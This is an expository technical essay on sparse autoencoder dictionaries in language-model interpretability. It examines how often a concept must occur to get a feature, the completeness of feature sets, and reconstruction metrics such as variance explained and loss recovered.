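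The researchers measured how often a concept occurs by searching for its name, with a space on each side, in a stand-in for the autoencoder's training text. They note that this causes false positives for words like "lead", which is both an element and a verb. The search must also miss names followed by a comma or a full stop.

### The presence curve

Chemical elements that appear often in the text almost always have a feature, while those with few or no mentions lack one. Templeton and colleagues then measured the relationship for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that vary widely in frequency and have single-word names with few other meanings, and checked for features in all three of their dictionaries.

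The presence curve plots presence against concept frequency. It rises from near zero for rare concepts to near one for common ones, and it starts rising at lower frequencies for larger dictionaries. The frequency a concept needed to get a feature was roughly similar across the four categories.

The most useful finding is where each curve crosses 50%. In all three dictionaries, this happened at a frequency slightly below one over the number of *alive* features. The number of alive features follows from the share that were dead:

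| Dictionary | Total features | Dead | Alive | One over alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones. If we used its total number of features, we would expect the 50% point near 1 in 34 million, which is almost three times too rare.

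When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive features, the three curves roughly overlapped. They describe the shared curve as resembling a sigmoid (an S shape) when plotted against the logarithm of frequency.

The alive count for the 34M dictionary is less reliable than the other two, because the sample of 10 million tokens used to identify dead features is short for features this rare. A feature that fires once in 11.7 million tokens, which is about the 50% point, would by chance stay silent in about 43% of such samples. The test therefore starts to count live features as dead at about the frequency the curve is meant to estimate. The problem is reduced because many features also respond to descriptions and related text, so they fire more often than the search finds the name. A longer sample would still probably have found more alive features and lowered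 the predicted threshold.

### A formula and some predictions

A logistic function gives a curve with the right shape. If $f$ is the concept's frequency and $N$ the number of alive features, we can write

$$P(\text{presence}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{c}{Nf}\right)^{s}}$$

At $f = c/N$ the fraction in brackets is 1 and the probability is 50%, so $c$ sets the position of the curve. Templeton and colleagues' result implies that $c$ is slightly below 1. The exponent $s$ sets the slope. Frequency and dictionary size enter only through their product $Nf$, so the curves of all dictionaries coincide when plotted against $Nf$.

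The formula is an illustration, since the paper gives no equation, fitted parameters or goodness of fit. The slope in particular is a guess. With $s = 2$, presence rises from 10% to 90% as frequency increases ninefold, and with $s = 1$ this takes an 81-fold increase. Here are the predictions for both slopes, with $c = 1$:

| The concept occurs once in | Slope $s$ | 1M dictionary | 4M dictionary | 34M dictionary |
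|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 2 | 51% | 88% | 99% |
| 1 million tokens | 1 | 51% | 73% | 92% |
| 10 million tokens | 2 | 1% | 7% | 58% |
| 10 million tokens | 1 | 9% | 21% | 54% |
| 1 billion tokens | 2 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The two slopes give similar probabilities near the threshold and differ most far below it. For a concept seen once in a billion tokens, the 34M dictionary's chance of having a feature is about 80 times higher under the shallow slope, though still tiny. Close to the threshold, the value of $c$ matters more. With $c = 0.8$ and $s = 2$, the 58% in the table becomes 68%.

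Templeton and colleagues use a concept's frequency to predict how large a dictionary must be to include a feature for it. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, they expect to need on the order of a billion alive features before finding one that uniquely represents it. Their largest dictionary would need about 85 times as many alive features to reach that number. If 65% of features were still dead, the dictionary would need almost three billion features in total. They extrapolate from only three dictionaries, which span an 11-fold range in alive features and all come from one layer of one model.

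The curve can also be used only for concepts that someone can count. A word search can count mentions of zinc but not instances of sarcasm, even though the same dictionaries have features for sarcasm.

### Why common concepts come first

The simplest explanation is that a dictionary has fewer features than there are concepts, and a feature for a common concept reduces the training loss on more tokens. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work this out for an idealised case. Each concept has its own direction in the activations, all these directions are perpendicular, and concept $i$ is present with strength 1 on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and absent from the rest.

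If the dictionary has no feature for concept $i$, the reconstruction misses it completely, which costs 1 each time it occurs. With a dedicated feature, the error disappears and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ remains. Adding the feature therefore lowers the average loss by

$$p_i(1 - \lambda)$$

For example, take $\lambda = 0.1$ and three concepts that occur on 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 tokens. Features for them would save 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.00009. A dictionary with room for two features should leave out the third concept. In general, the best use of $N$ features is to assign one to each of the $N$ most frequent concepts.

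This predicts a step, where presence jumps from 0 to 1 at a single frequency, but the measured curve rises gradually. Several things could smooth the step. Errors in the name search put some concepts at the wrong frequency, and some of the human judgements will be wrong. Concepts also differ in strength. Under squared error, missing a concept with strength $a$ adds about $p_i a^2$ to the loss, so a concept that is twice as strong can be four times as rare and still get a feature. Training also may not find the best allocation.

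The amount of training data could also set a threshold for how common a concept must be to get a feature. Templeton and colleagues suppose that a concept has to appear some fixed number of times in training before an autoencoder learns a feature for it. If that number were 1,000, for example, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a trillion training tokens. The data needed to learn $N$ features would then grow in proportion to $N$.

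A dictionary can miss rare concepts because it has too few features or because it was trained on too little data, and the published curves don't separate these causes. Training two dictionaries of the same size on different amounts of text would help distinguish them. If the frequency at which half of concepts have a feature changed with more text, the amount of data would be part of the cause.

Templeton and colleagues also leave open whether a concept's frequency matters in the autoencoders' training data or in the language model's. The autoencoders were trained on text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training data, so a word that is rare in one is rare in the other. The language model may represent a rarely mentioned element only weakly, in which case there might be little for a bigger dictionary to capture.

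### What Zipf's law does and doesn't explain

The allocation argument says which concepts come first but not how rare the last one will be. For that we need to know how quickly frequency falls as we go down the list. Zipf's law is a common pattern in which the $r$th most frequent item has a frequency of

$$f_r = \frac{C}{r}$$

If the $N$ alive features go to the $N$ most frequent concepts, one each, the rarest concept with a feature has rank $N$ and frequency $C/N$. This matches the threshold $c/N$ from the presence curve, with $c = C$. The threshold is inversely proportional to $N$, which would explain why the three curves overlap after rescaling. Templeton and colleagues suggest a connection to Zipf's law in a footnote but call it speculative.

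But the law says nothing about why $c$ should be close to 1. It fixes only ratios: the millionth concept is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth for any value of $C$. To find $C$, we have to know how many concepts a token carries on average. Call this number $K$. Adding up the frequencies of $M$ concepts gives

$$K = C\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{M}\right) \approx C(\ln M + 0.58)$$

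For a billion concepts, the bracket is about 21.3. The threshold then depends heavily on $K$:

| Concepts per token ($K$) | $c$ | Threshold for 11.7 million alive features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 1 in 250 million |
| 21.3 | 1 | 1 in 11.7 million |
| 100 | 4.7 | 1 in 2.5 million |

In the last row, the law can't hold exactly for the most common concepts. No concept can be present on more than 100% of tokens, so the law would have to flatten out at the top of the list. The closeness of $c$ to 1 may also be a coincidence, because $c$ depends on $K$, whose right value nobody knows, and on how frequency is measured. For example, if the name search finds only half of a concept's occurrences, the measured $c$ is half the true one.

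The overlap of the curves is better evidence because it depends on the exponent. If frequency fell as $1/r^{1.5}$, the threshold would fall as $1/N^{1.5}$. Between the smallest and largest dictionary, the threshold would drop 39-fold instead of 11-fold, and the rescaled curves would be more than a factor of three apart.

Two measurements of how firing rates fall with rank give different values for the exponent. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 features on the second layer of Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the features by firing rate over 100,000 unseen tokens and found exponents between 1.00 and 1.20 in the middle of the range, close to Zipf's law. The rarest features fired much less often than the law predicts. A feature that fires once in a million tokens will usually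 not fire at all in a sample this small, which may explain part of the drop.

Michaud and colleagues got flatter slopes from two of Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders, 0.74 with 16,000 features and 0.57 with 32,000. They infer from these slopes that $\alpha$ is roughly 0.5 to 0.7 in a law of the form $1/r^{1+\alpha}$, but in that formula a slope of 0.57 would make $\alpha$ negative.

Neither measurement is of concepts themselves, because a dictionary's firing rates also depend on how it divides concepts into features. A single feature in a small dictionary can split into several in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in the 1M dictionary, two in the 4M dictionary and eleven more specific ones in the 34M dictionary. Splitting leaves fewer than $N$ features for new concepts. Larger dictionaries also add features for new concepts, such as a group of earthquake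 features that had no counterpart among the nearby features of the smallest dictionary.

### The same threshold with a different allocation

The curves could even overlap if most features went to concepts that already had a feature. Michaud and colleagues use the term "feature manifolds" for concepts that vary continuously, such as the time of day, which a model might represent along a circle. An autoencoder can cover the circle with many features that each fire on a short arc, and every additional feature reduces the loss a little.

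In their model, the loss on such a concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ features, and the frequency of the $r$th concept falls as $r^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, features pile up on the common manifolds, and the number of concepts with at least one feature grows only as

$$D \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

In one simulation with a single manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

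We can use this to find the frequency of the rarest covered concept, which is the one with rank $D$:

$$f_D \propto D^{-(1+\alpha)} \propto N^{-(1+\beta)}$$

The threshold's scaling with $N$ no longer depends on the exponent $\alpha$. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on points spread over hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, so the threshold would fall almost exactly as $1/N$. From 1.0 to 11.7 million alive features, it would drop 13-fold, compared with 11-fold under Zipf's law with one feature per concept. Curves that overlap only approximately are too imprecise to distinguish these two cases, so their agreement is weak evidence that each new feature represents a new concept.

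Real dictionaries may not behave this way. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a concept could be present more or less strongly, extra features stopped helping the toy autoencoders after about two per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic but do not claim to have settled the question.

### Synthetic data with known frequencies

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so researchers also test allocation on artificial data built from concepts they chose themselves. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) drew 800 random directions in a 20-dimensional space and divided them into ten clusters of 80. To make each data point, they picked a cluster, with probabilities following Zipf's law, and combined eight of its directions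 with random strengths. They then trained a TopK autoencoder with only 80 features and matched each feature to a true direction, maximizing the total similarity of the pairs.

The number of features matched to cluster $i$, which has probability $p_i$, approximately followed

$$D_i = 80 \cdot \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

This $\beta$, which is unrelated to the one for manifolds, is about 1.4 in the main text. The separate estimates were 1.34, 1.46, 1.35 and 1.26 for frequency distributions of increasing skew. A value above 1 means common clusters get a larger share of the features than of the data. For the least skewed distribution, the formula gives 36 of the 80 features (45%) to the most common cluster, which supplies 34% of the data. The rarest cluster supplies 3.4% of the data and gets one or two features.

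This supports the general idea that a dictionary gives more capacity to common directions, but the allocation is much more gradual than the idealised argument predicts. Every direction in the top cluster is twice as frequent as any direction in the second, so a dictionary that assigned features strictly in order of frequency would have given all 80 to the top cluster. The assumptions behind that strict rule don't hold here, because 800 directions in 20 dimensions overlap heavily and one feature can partly represent several of them.

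The overlap also makes it hard to tell whether a matched feature is dedicated to its direction. In a version with equally likely clusters, the average match had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. In 20 dimensions, the closest of 800 random directions to a random vector would typically have a similarity of about 0.67. So the experiment is better evidence about which cluster a feature leans towards than about presence as the presence curve defines it.

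Song and colleagues also built a larger example with 400,000 directions in 50,000 clusters. Its frequencies fall slowly at first and then very steeply, to imitate word frequencies. This time they trained each autoencoder more than once and checked whether the same features reappeared. Frequent features were more reproducible, and the relationship grew stronger as they increased the dictionary from 80 to 10,000 features. They describe the pattern as a continuum and found no threshold.

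Their results on a real language model are similar. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and paired up the features of independent runs:

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

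One over the number of features is 61 per million here, close to the boundary between the second and third rows. Similarity declines steadily across that boundary. These are firing rates of features that exist, so the table doesn't show how many concepts have no feature. It does suggest that whether a rare concept gets a feature depends partly on the training run. The presence curve for Claude 3 Sonnet is based on one run for each dictionary size, so it doesn't show how much the result for a given element or city would vary between runs.

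### Other models

A limited search found no replications of the presence curve on other models. Michaud and colleagues note that their theory agrees with the Claude 3 Sonnet result, but they did not repeat the experiment. The claim that the 50% point lies near one over the number of alive features therefore rests on a single 2024 study.

At least one case from outside language models fits the general pattern. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) trained autoencoders on the internal representations of image models and compared their features with human labels for photographs of birds. One dictionary had no dedicated feature for purple underparts, which very few of the birds have. The paper attributes the gap to too little training signal. A single missing feature isn't enough to show that a threshold exists, or where it lies.

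The same paper found that in an untrained autoencoder, the best match between features and human labels improved as the dictionary grew, because a larger pool of random features is more likely to contain one that fits by accident. Any replication would have to account for this, since a study that searched the whole dictionary for the best match to each concept could find features for more concepts in larger dictionaries even if training contributed nothing. Templeton and colleagues partly avoided this problem by looking only at the five strongest features and requiring an explanation that names the concept.

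Researchers could attempt a replication with open autoencoders, but they would need large ones. If the rule holds, a dictionary with 16,000 alive features has its 50% point near 1 in 16,000 tokens, and very few cities or vegetables are mentioned that often. One of the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Michaud and colleagues examined has 262,000 features. If nearly all of them are alive, its 50% point should be near 1 in 262,000 tokens, which would give researchers more names on both sides of the threshold.

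## Whether the presence curve shows that a feature set is complete

The presence curve suggests an argument about whole dictionaries:

1. A concept's frequency and the number of alive features predict well whether a dictionary has a feature for the concept.
2. Therefore we know which concepts the dictionary covers.
3. Therefore a large enough dictionary would cover everything the model knows.

Templeton and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They have no estimate of how many exist, don't know how they would recognise a full set, and wonder whether "all the features" is the right way to think about it. Still, because the curve rises to nearly 100% and each larger dictionary reaches rarer concepts, readers could easily assume that a large enough dictionary would be complete.

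*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines completeness as every concept having a feature. Checking this directly would require a list of all the model's concepts, which nobody has, so the paper uses how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations as a measure instead. The presence curve is closer to the definition because it is based on whether individual concepts have features, but it can only cover a sample of concepts.

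### Concepts that are easy to count

The sample consists only of single-word names with few other meanings. This rules out London boroughs such as Tower Hamlets, whose name has two words, and Brent, whose name also refers to a grade of crude oil. The restriction is a sensible way to get reliable frequencies, but it leaves out most kinds of concept.

The same dictionaries have a feature for biding one's time. One of the texts that strongly activates it includes the line "We must put up with this humiliation, stifle our tears", which a search for "biding" would miss. Procedures are even harder to count, because a model might, for example, keep track of open brackets on thousands of tokens without the text ever mentioning them.

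The presence test has the same bias. It is based on the features that fire on the last token of a prompt ending in the concept's name, which works for "zinc". But an argument's circularity becomes clear only over several sentences, and no single token names it.

A language model could estimate how often an abstract concept occurs, much as Claude rated snippets for Anthropic's sensitivity test. That test covered about 20 million tokens. A concept at the largest dictionary's 50% point would occur about twice in that much text, so finding 100 instances would take over a billion tokens. Until someone makes such estimates, we don't know whether abstract concepts follow the same curve. They might not, because a concept that the model represents more weakly than a name has to be more common to get its own feature.

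### From an average to particular concepts

The procedure seems to work reasonably well on average for the names tested, although it examines only five of the up to 300 features that may be active on a typical token, and relies on a machine-written explanation and a human judgement. The curve wouldn't start near zero if the procedure often accepted features wrongly, and it wouldn't get close to 100% for common names if the procedure often missed features that were there.

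But a feature that passes the test may still miss most other uses of the concept, as the brain sciences feature did. Anthropic looked at the 50 features that responded to the most snippets about a topic and found that different features fired on different groups of snippets. The researchers take this to mean that the model represents these groups quite differently. A test on a single prompt therefore covers only one of the groups.

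The curve also gives only the probability that a concept has a feature, so it doesn't show which concepts are covered. Suppose 100 names sit exactly at the 50% point. The same 50 might get a feature in every training run while the other 50 never do, or each name might have an even chance in every run. The curve would look the same in both cases, but two dictionaries trained from different random starting points would together cover 50 names in the first case and about 75 in the second.

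The truth probably lies between these. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained with different random seeds often learn different sets of features. More data may reduce the differences. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders needed much less training data to reconstruct activations well than to find the same features reliably. A dictionary that looks complete judging by its reconstruction error may therefore still contain some features that depend on the random seed.

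A larger dictionary may also lack features that a smaller one had. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* went through 22 safety-related features from the 1M dictionary and found related features in the 34M dictionary for only seven. This was one reader's informal count, and a feature that had split into narrower ones could easily seem to have disappeared. Still, it is a reason to check that a larger dictionary covers the concepts the smaller one did.

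### Rare for the autoencoder or rare for the model

Names that were rare in the autoencoders' training text were also rare in Claude 3 Sonnet's, so the presence curve can't show which of the two frequencies affects whether a name has a feature. A larger dictionary would help only if the limit is how often the name appears in the autoencoders' text.

An experiment could separate the two by using invented town names. We would train a small language model on text in which some of the names are common and others rare, then train an autoencoder on the model's activations for different text, where we set the frequencies independently. The possible outcomes are:

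| Name in the model's text | Name in the autoencoder's text | Only the autoencoder's text matters | Only the model's text matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | Feature | Feature | Feature |
| Common | Rare | No feature | Feature | No feature |
| Rare | Common | Feature | No feature | No feature |
| Rare | Rare | No feature | No feature | No feature |

The data from Claude 3 Sonnet cover only the top and bottom rows, where all three explanations agree. The experiment would need many names in each row and several training runs with the names swapped between rows, so that a name's spelling couldn't explain the result.

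Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) carried out part of this design in *Decoding Dark Matter*, where they changed only the autoencoder's training text. They started with an autoencoder with 16,384 features for Google's Gemma 2B. Using 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a query, they retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general web collection and continued training the autoencoder on that text. For comparison, they continued training the same autoencoder on the whole collection.

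To see which words each version covered, they listed the ten tokens that each feature most promotes as the model's next output. The lists from the version trained on the retrieved text included significantly more of the rare tokens from physics papers, many of them physics terms. Both versions used the same language model, so the difference must have come from the text used to train the autoencoder. This isn't a direct test of presence, because a token can appear on one of these lists without having a dedicated feature.

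Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, varied the model as well. They took the original and chat-tuned versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a small open model, and trained two autoencoders for each, one on web text and one on chat conversations. Then they measured how well the four autoencoders reconstructed a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The autoencoder trained on chat text for the original model did better than the one trained on web text for the chat model, so the text mattered more than the model version.

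Both results make it likely that the autoencoder's training text is part of the cause, but the model's training text may be too. The two Qwen models differ only in their later tuning, so the comparison doesn't vary how often a concept appeared in their original training text. Kissane and colleagues also trained only one autoencoder for each combination.

### The missing London boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. Anyone who used the dictionary as an inventory of the model's knowledge would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't know the rest.

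The researchers take this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they found, and that larger autoencoders might extract them. That is plausible, but a model can store information about a borough without having a dedicated direction for it in the layer they studied. The representation might form in a later layer. The model might also retrieve the name from its weights when someone asks for a list, without representing the borough separately each time a text mentions it.

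A third possibility is that several broader features together identify the borough, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Five features that are each on or off have 32 combinations, enough to give every London borough its own. A dictionary can therefore distinguish more concepts than it has features.

Combinations of features can be ambiguous, though. After a sentence that compares Albany with Los Angeles, the model's activation might contain both "in New York state" and "large non-capital city", even though the text hasn't mentioned New York City. A dedicated feature for New York City wouldn't have this problem. It would also be easier to find, because a researcher looking for a combination has to guess which features belong to it.

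The bird-photograph study, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, measured how much groups of features help. For each labelled attribute, such as a striped belly, the procedure was:

1. Find the feature whose firing best matches the images with that label.
2. Set aside the labelled images on which it fires, and find the feature that best matches the rest.
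3. Keep the new feature if it improves the overall match, and stop at three features.

The group counts as detecting the attribute if any of its features fires. Suppose 100 images have the label. One feature fires on 50 of them, another fires on 30 of the remaining 50, and neither fires on images without the label. The best single feature has an F1 score of 0.67, while the pair scores 0.89.

Groups matched the labels better than single features for all four types of autoencoder. Some of this advantage comes from the method, because a group that starts with the best single feature and accepts only improvements can't score lower than that feature on the images used to build it. In this study, only one feature in a group has to fire, whereas in the New York City example both features have to fire to identify the city. The result therefore supports the idea that different features cover different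 instances of a concept, but only indirectly supports the idea that broad features intersect to pick out a narrow concept.

Even the groups scored well below a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a concept directly from the activation. Some information about the attributes was in the activations but didn't show up in any small group of features.

To help explain the missing boroughs, we could also train one probe on the activations and another on the autoencoder's reconstructions. If both can detect a borough, the existing features carry the information jointly. If only the probe on the activations can, the autoencoder has lost it. If neither can, the model probably doesn't represent the borough in a simple form at that layer, and a larger dictionary there is unlikely to help.

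### One concept, eleven features

Presence is a yes-or-no measure, so San Francisco counts once whether a dictionary has one feature for it or several. The smallest dictionary has one, and the largest has eleven. Researchers call the replacement of a broad feature by several narrower ones feature splitting, and the narrower features' decoder vectors are close to the broad feature's.

Splitting can use up a lot of capacity. If each of the roughly one million alive features in the smallest dictionary had split into eleven, the resulting features would account for 11.3 million of the 11.7 million alive features in the largest, leaving almost no room for new concepts. The presence curve is good evidence that this didn't happen, since the larger dictionaries have features for names that the smaller ones lack. The forum post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* likewise found that larger autoencoders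 learn both features similar to those of smaller ones and entirely new features.

The post also combined features from autoencoders of different sizes into a "Frankenstein" model, which outperformed ordinary autoencoders with the same number of features. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't use a large dictionary's capacity as well as it could. However, the combined model tended to have more features active per token, which makes the comparison less fair.

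It isn't always clear whether a split adds coverage. If one of the eleven San Francisco features responds to a particular neighbourhood, it adds a concept for someone interested in neighbourhoods but is redundant for someone interested in cities. Zhang and Wang describe this as a problem of granularity. A dictionary with fewer features than the right number of concepts will leave some out or mix them together, and one with more will have dead or duplicate features. But the right number depends on how much detail we want, so a dictionary could be complete for cities and far from complete for streets.

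More features can make a dictionary respond less reliably to a concept. In the bird study, researchers edited photographs to change one attribute, such as making a plain breast spotted, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. With TopK autoencoders, the match to the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Not all the other types of autoencoder showed this pattern. The study also used image models and dictionaries of at most 4,096 features, so the result may not apply to language models.

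### The dark matter argument

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah, who worked on the Claude 3 Sonnet research, argued that most features may be too rare to find. The largest dictionary in that research had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops there and which streets intersect. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, there should be at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer.

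Olah makes the same point about people. Claude can identify him, but the dictionary is nowhere near having a "Chris Olah" feature. There might also be very large numbers of features for memorised text. He compares all these missing features to dark matter, which astronomers can't see but whose influence they can observe. He suggests that finding features below a certain frequency may be practically impossible without a major advance.

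A sparse autoencoder with a hundred times the 13 million features Olah mentions would have 1.3 billion features and, according to the presence curve, would cover concepts that occur about once in 1.3 billion tokens. If the training data has to grow in proportion, it also increases a hundredfold. Training would then take roughly 10,000 times as much computing power, because the computation scales with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues expect that getting all the features in all layers with current methods would take much more computing power than training the language model did.

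Olah notes that rare features are less important because they are uncommon, but together they could still matter. If concept frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, the concepts ranked between 13 million and 1.3 billion account for about 21% of all occurrences of the top 1.3 billion. If frequency falls as $1/r^{1.2}$ instead, their share is only about 2%. Measured firing rates don't show which assumption is closer to the truth. A rare concept can also matter for reasons other than its frequency, for example if it signals a dangerous request.

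The argument assumes, among other things, that a model needs a dedicated feature for a coffee shop to store information about it. If the model instead represents the shop by combining features for "café", a neighbourhood and the words of its name, there may be no missing feature to find. The London boroughs example doesn't rule this out, because the model could represent boroughs by combining features too.

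Another assumption is that the threshold stays inversely proportional to the number of alive features in dictionaries far larger than the three measured so far. If it falls more slowly, rare concepts will need even larger dictionaries.

The calculation also assumes that we train on general text. Suppose a physics term occurs once in a billion tokens overall, but only in physics texts, which make up a thousandth of the total. In a collection of physics texts, it occurs once in a million tokens. If the presence curve holds there, an autoencoder would need about a million alive features, instead of a billion, to have an even chance of including one for the term. Muhamed and colleagues trained specialised autoencoders based on this idea. The approach works only for subjects that someone has thought to look for.

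Changes to training might help as well. The ordinary loss is an average over tokens, so a large error on a rare concept hardly affects it. Muhamed and colleagues also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to tokens with large errors:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{t L_j}\right)$$

Here $L_j$ is the loss on token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $t$ sets the strength of the tilt. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 1.04. The tilted loss is about 1.4 with $t = 1$ and 4.1 with $t = 5$, and it approaches the maximum of 5 as $t$ increases. The researchers report that tilting covers more rare concepts but makes individual features less precise at controlling a concept.

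*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) addresses why sparse autoencoders learn rare features slowly. If a concept is present on a fraction $\rho$ of inputs, the average training signal for its decoder vector is proportional to $\rho$. The paper proposes a method that divides out this factor, and reports better learning of rare features on artificial data. The data has 16,384 true features and the dictionary is the same size, so it has room for all of them. Faster learning would reduce the data needed, but it wouldn't make room for a billion concepts in a dictionary of 12 million features.

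None of these methods has shown the improvement of several orders of magnitude that Olah considers necessary, so his concern remains reasonable for dictionaries meant to cover everything, though it is much weaker for those meant to cover only a chosen subject.

### What the curve can forecast

Someone who can count how often concepts occur can use the curve to forecast their average coverage. If 100 single-word names each occur once in 10 million tokens, the illustrative formula with a slope of 2 implies that about 58 of them should have a feature in the 34M dictionary. The forecast is sensitive to errors in the count. It falls to 26 if half the matches for these names are words with another meaning, and rises to 85 if the search misses half of the real mentions.

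Even with the presence curve, we wouldn't know which names have features, how reliably those features fire, or whether the model represents the remaining names in some other way. We also can't use the curve to measure what share of the model's knowledge the dictionary covers. That would require a list of everything the model represents, and finding out what belongs on that list is one of the main reasons to train a sparse autoencoder.

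## Whether a feature set that reconstructs activations captures the model's behaviour

To test a whole dictionary without a list of everything the model represents, we can check how well the autoencoder's reconstructions can replace the real activations. Researchers mostly use two measures: variance explained, which compares the reconstructions with the activations directly, and loss recovered, which compares how well the model predicts text when it runs on each.

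### Variance explained

If $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, then

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an autoencoder that always outputs the average activation scores 0.

Variance explained weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not later layers use it. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and the model's next word depends only on the second. An autoencoder that reproduces the first coordinate exactly and always outputs the average for the second explains 99% of the variance, but loses all the information that determines the next word. We have to run the model on the reconstructions to find out whether they have lost such information.

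### Loss recovered

A language model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. We measure it three times on the same text: with the original activations, with the reconstructions, and with every activation set to zero (zero ablation). Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{sub}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

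For example, if the original loss is 2.0, the substituted loss is 2.2 and the zero-ablated loss is 10, the autoencoder recovers (10 − 2.2)/(10 − 2.0) = 97.5% of the loss. But the model's perplexity, $e$ to the power of the loss, rises by 22%, from 7.4 to 9.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

The percentage looks good because the baseline is so bad. A loss of 10 is what we would get from guessing at random among 22,000 tokens. The same substituted loss of 2.2 scores lower against better baselines:

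| Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97.5% |
| 6 | 95% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 3 | 80% |

With the zero-ablation baseline, the substituted loss could rise to 2.8, which more than doubles the perplexity, and the autoencoder would still recover 90%.

Gao and colleagues ran into this problem with their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features. It recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. They consider the second figure the more natural measure. Loss falls slowly as computing power increases, so this figure doesn't mean that 90% of the model's ability is gone. If loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, for instance, where $C$ is computing power, a model trained with a tenth of the computing power would have a loss only 12% higher. That difference is not negligible,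 because developers use ten times as much computing power to get an improvement of that size.

Loss recovered also compares predictions with the text, not with the original model's predictions. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 at one position and 0.2 at another, and the substituted model gives 0.2 and 0.8. The average loss is the same, so the score is 100%, although the predictions differ at both positions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Gao and colleagues also measure, compares the two models' predictions and is zero only if they match.

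### How the fit improves with scale

Both measures improve smoothly as autoencoders grow. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the training loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, provided they chose the best number of features and training steps for each amount. Their three final autoencoders each explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 features active per token on average.

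Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of variance that a TopK autoencoder on GPT-4 leaves unexplained, given $n$ features of which $k$ are active on each token:

$$U(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The formula implies these values for variance explained:

| Features ($n$) | $k = 32$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 49% | 57% |
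| 131,072 | 58% | 66% |
| 16.8 million | 70% | 77% |
| No limit | 80% | 82% |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the dictionaries used for the fit, which had on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 features. The formula levels off because its second term doesn't depend on $n$. Gao and colleagues included a term like this because it much improved the fit. They suggest that activations may contain noise or some other structure that sparse features can't capture.

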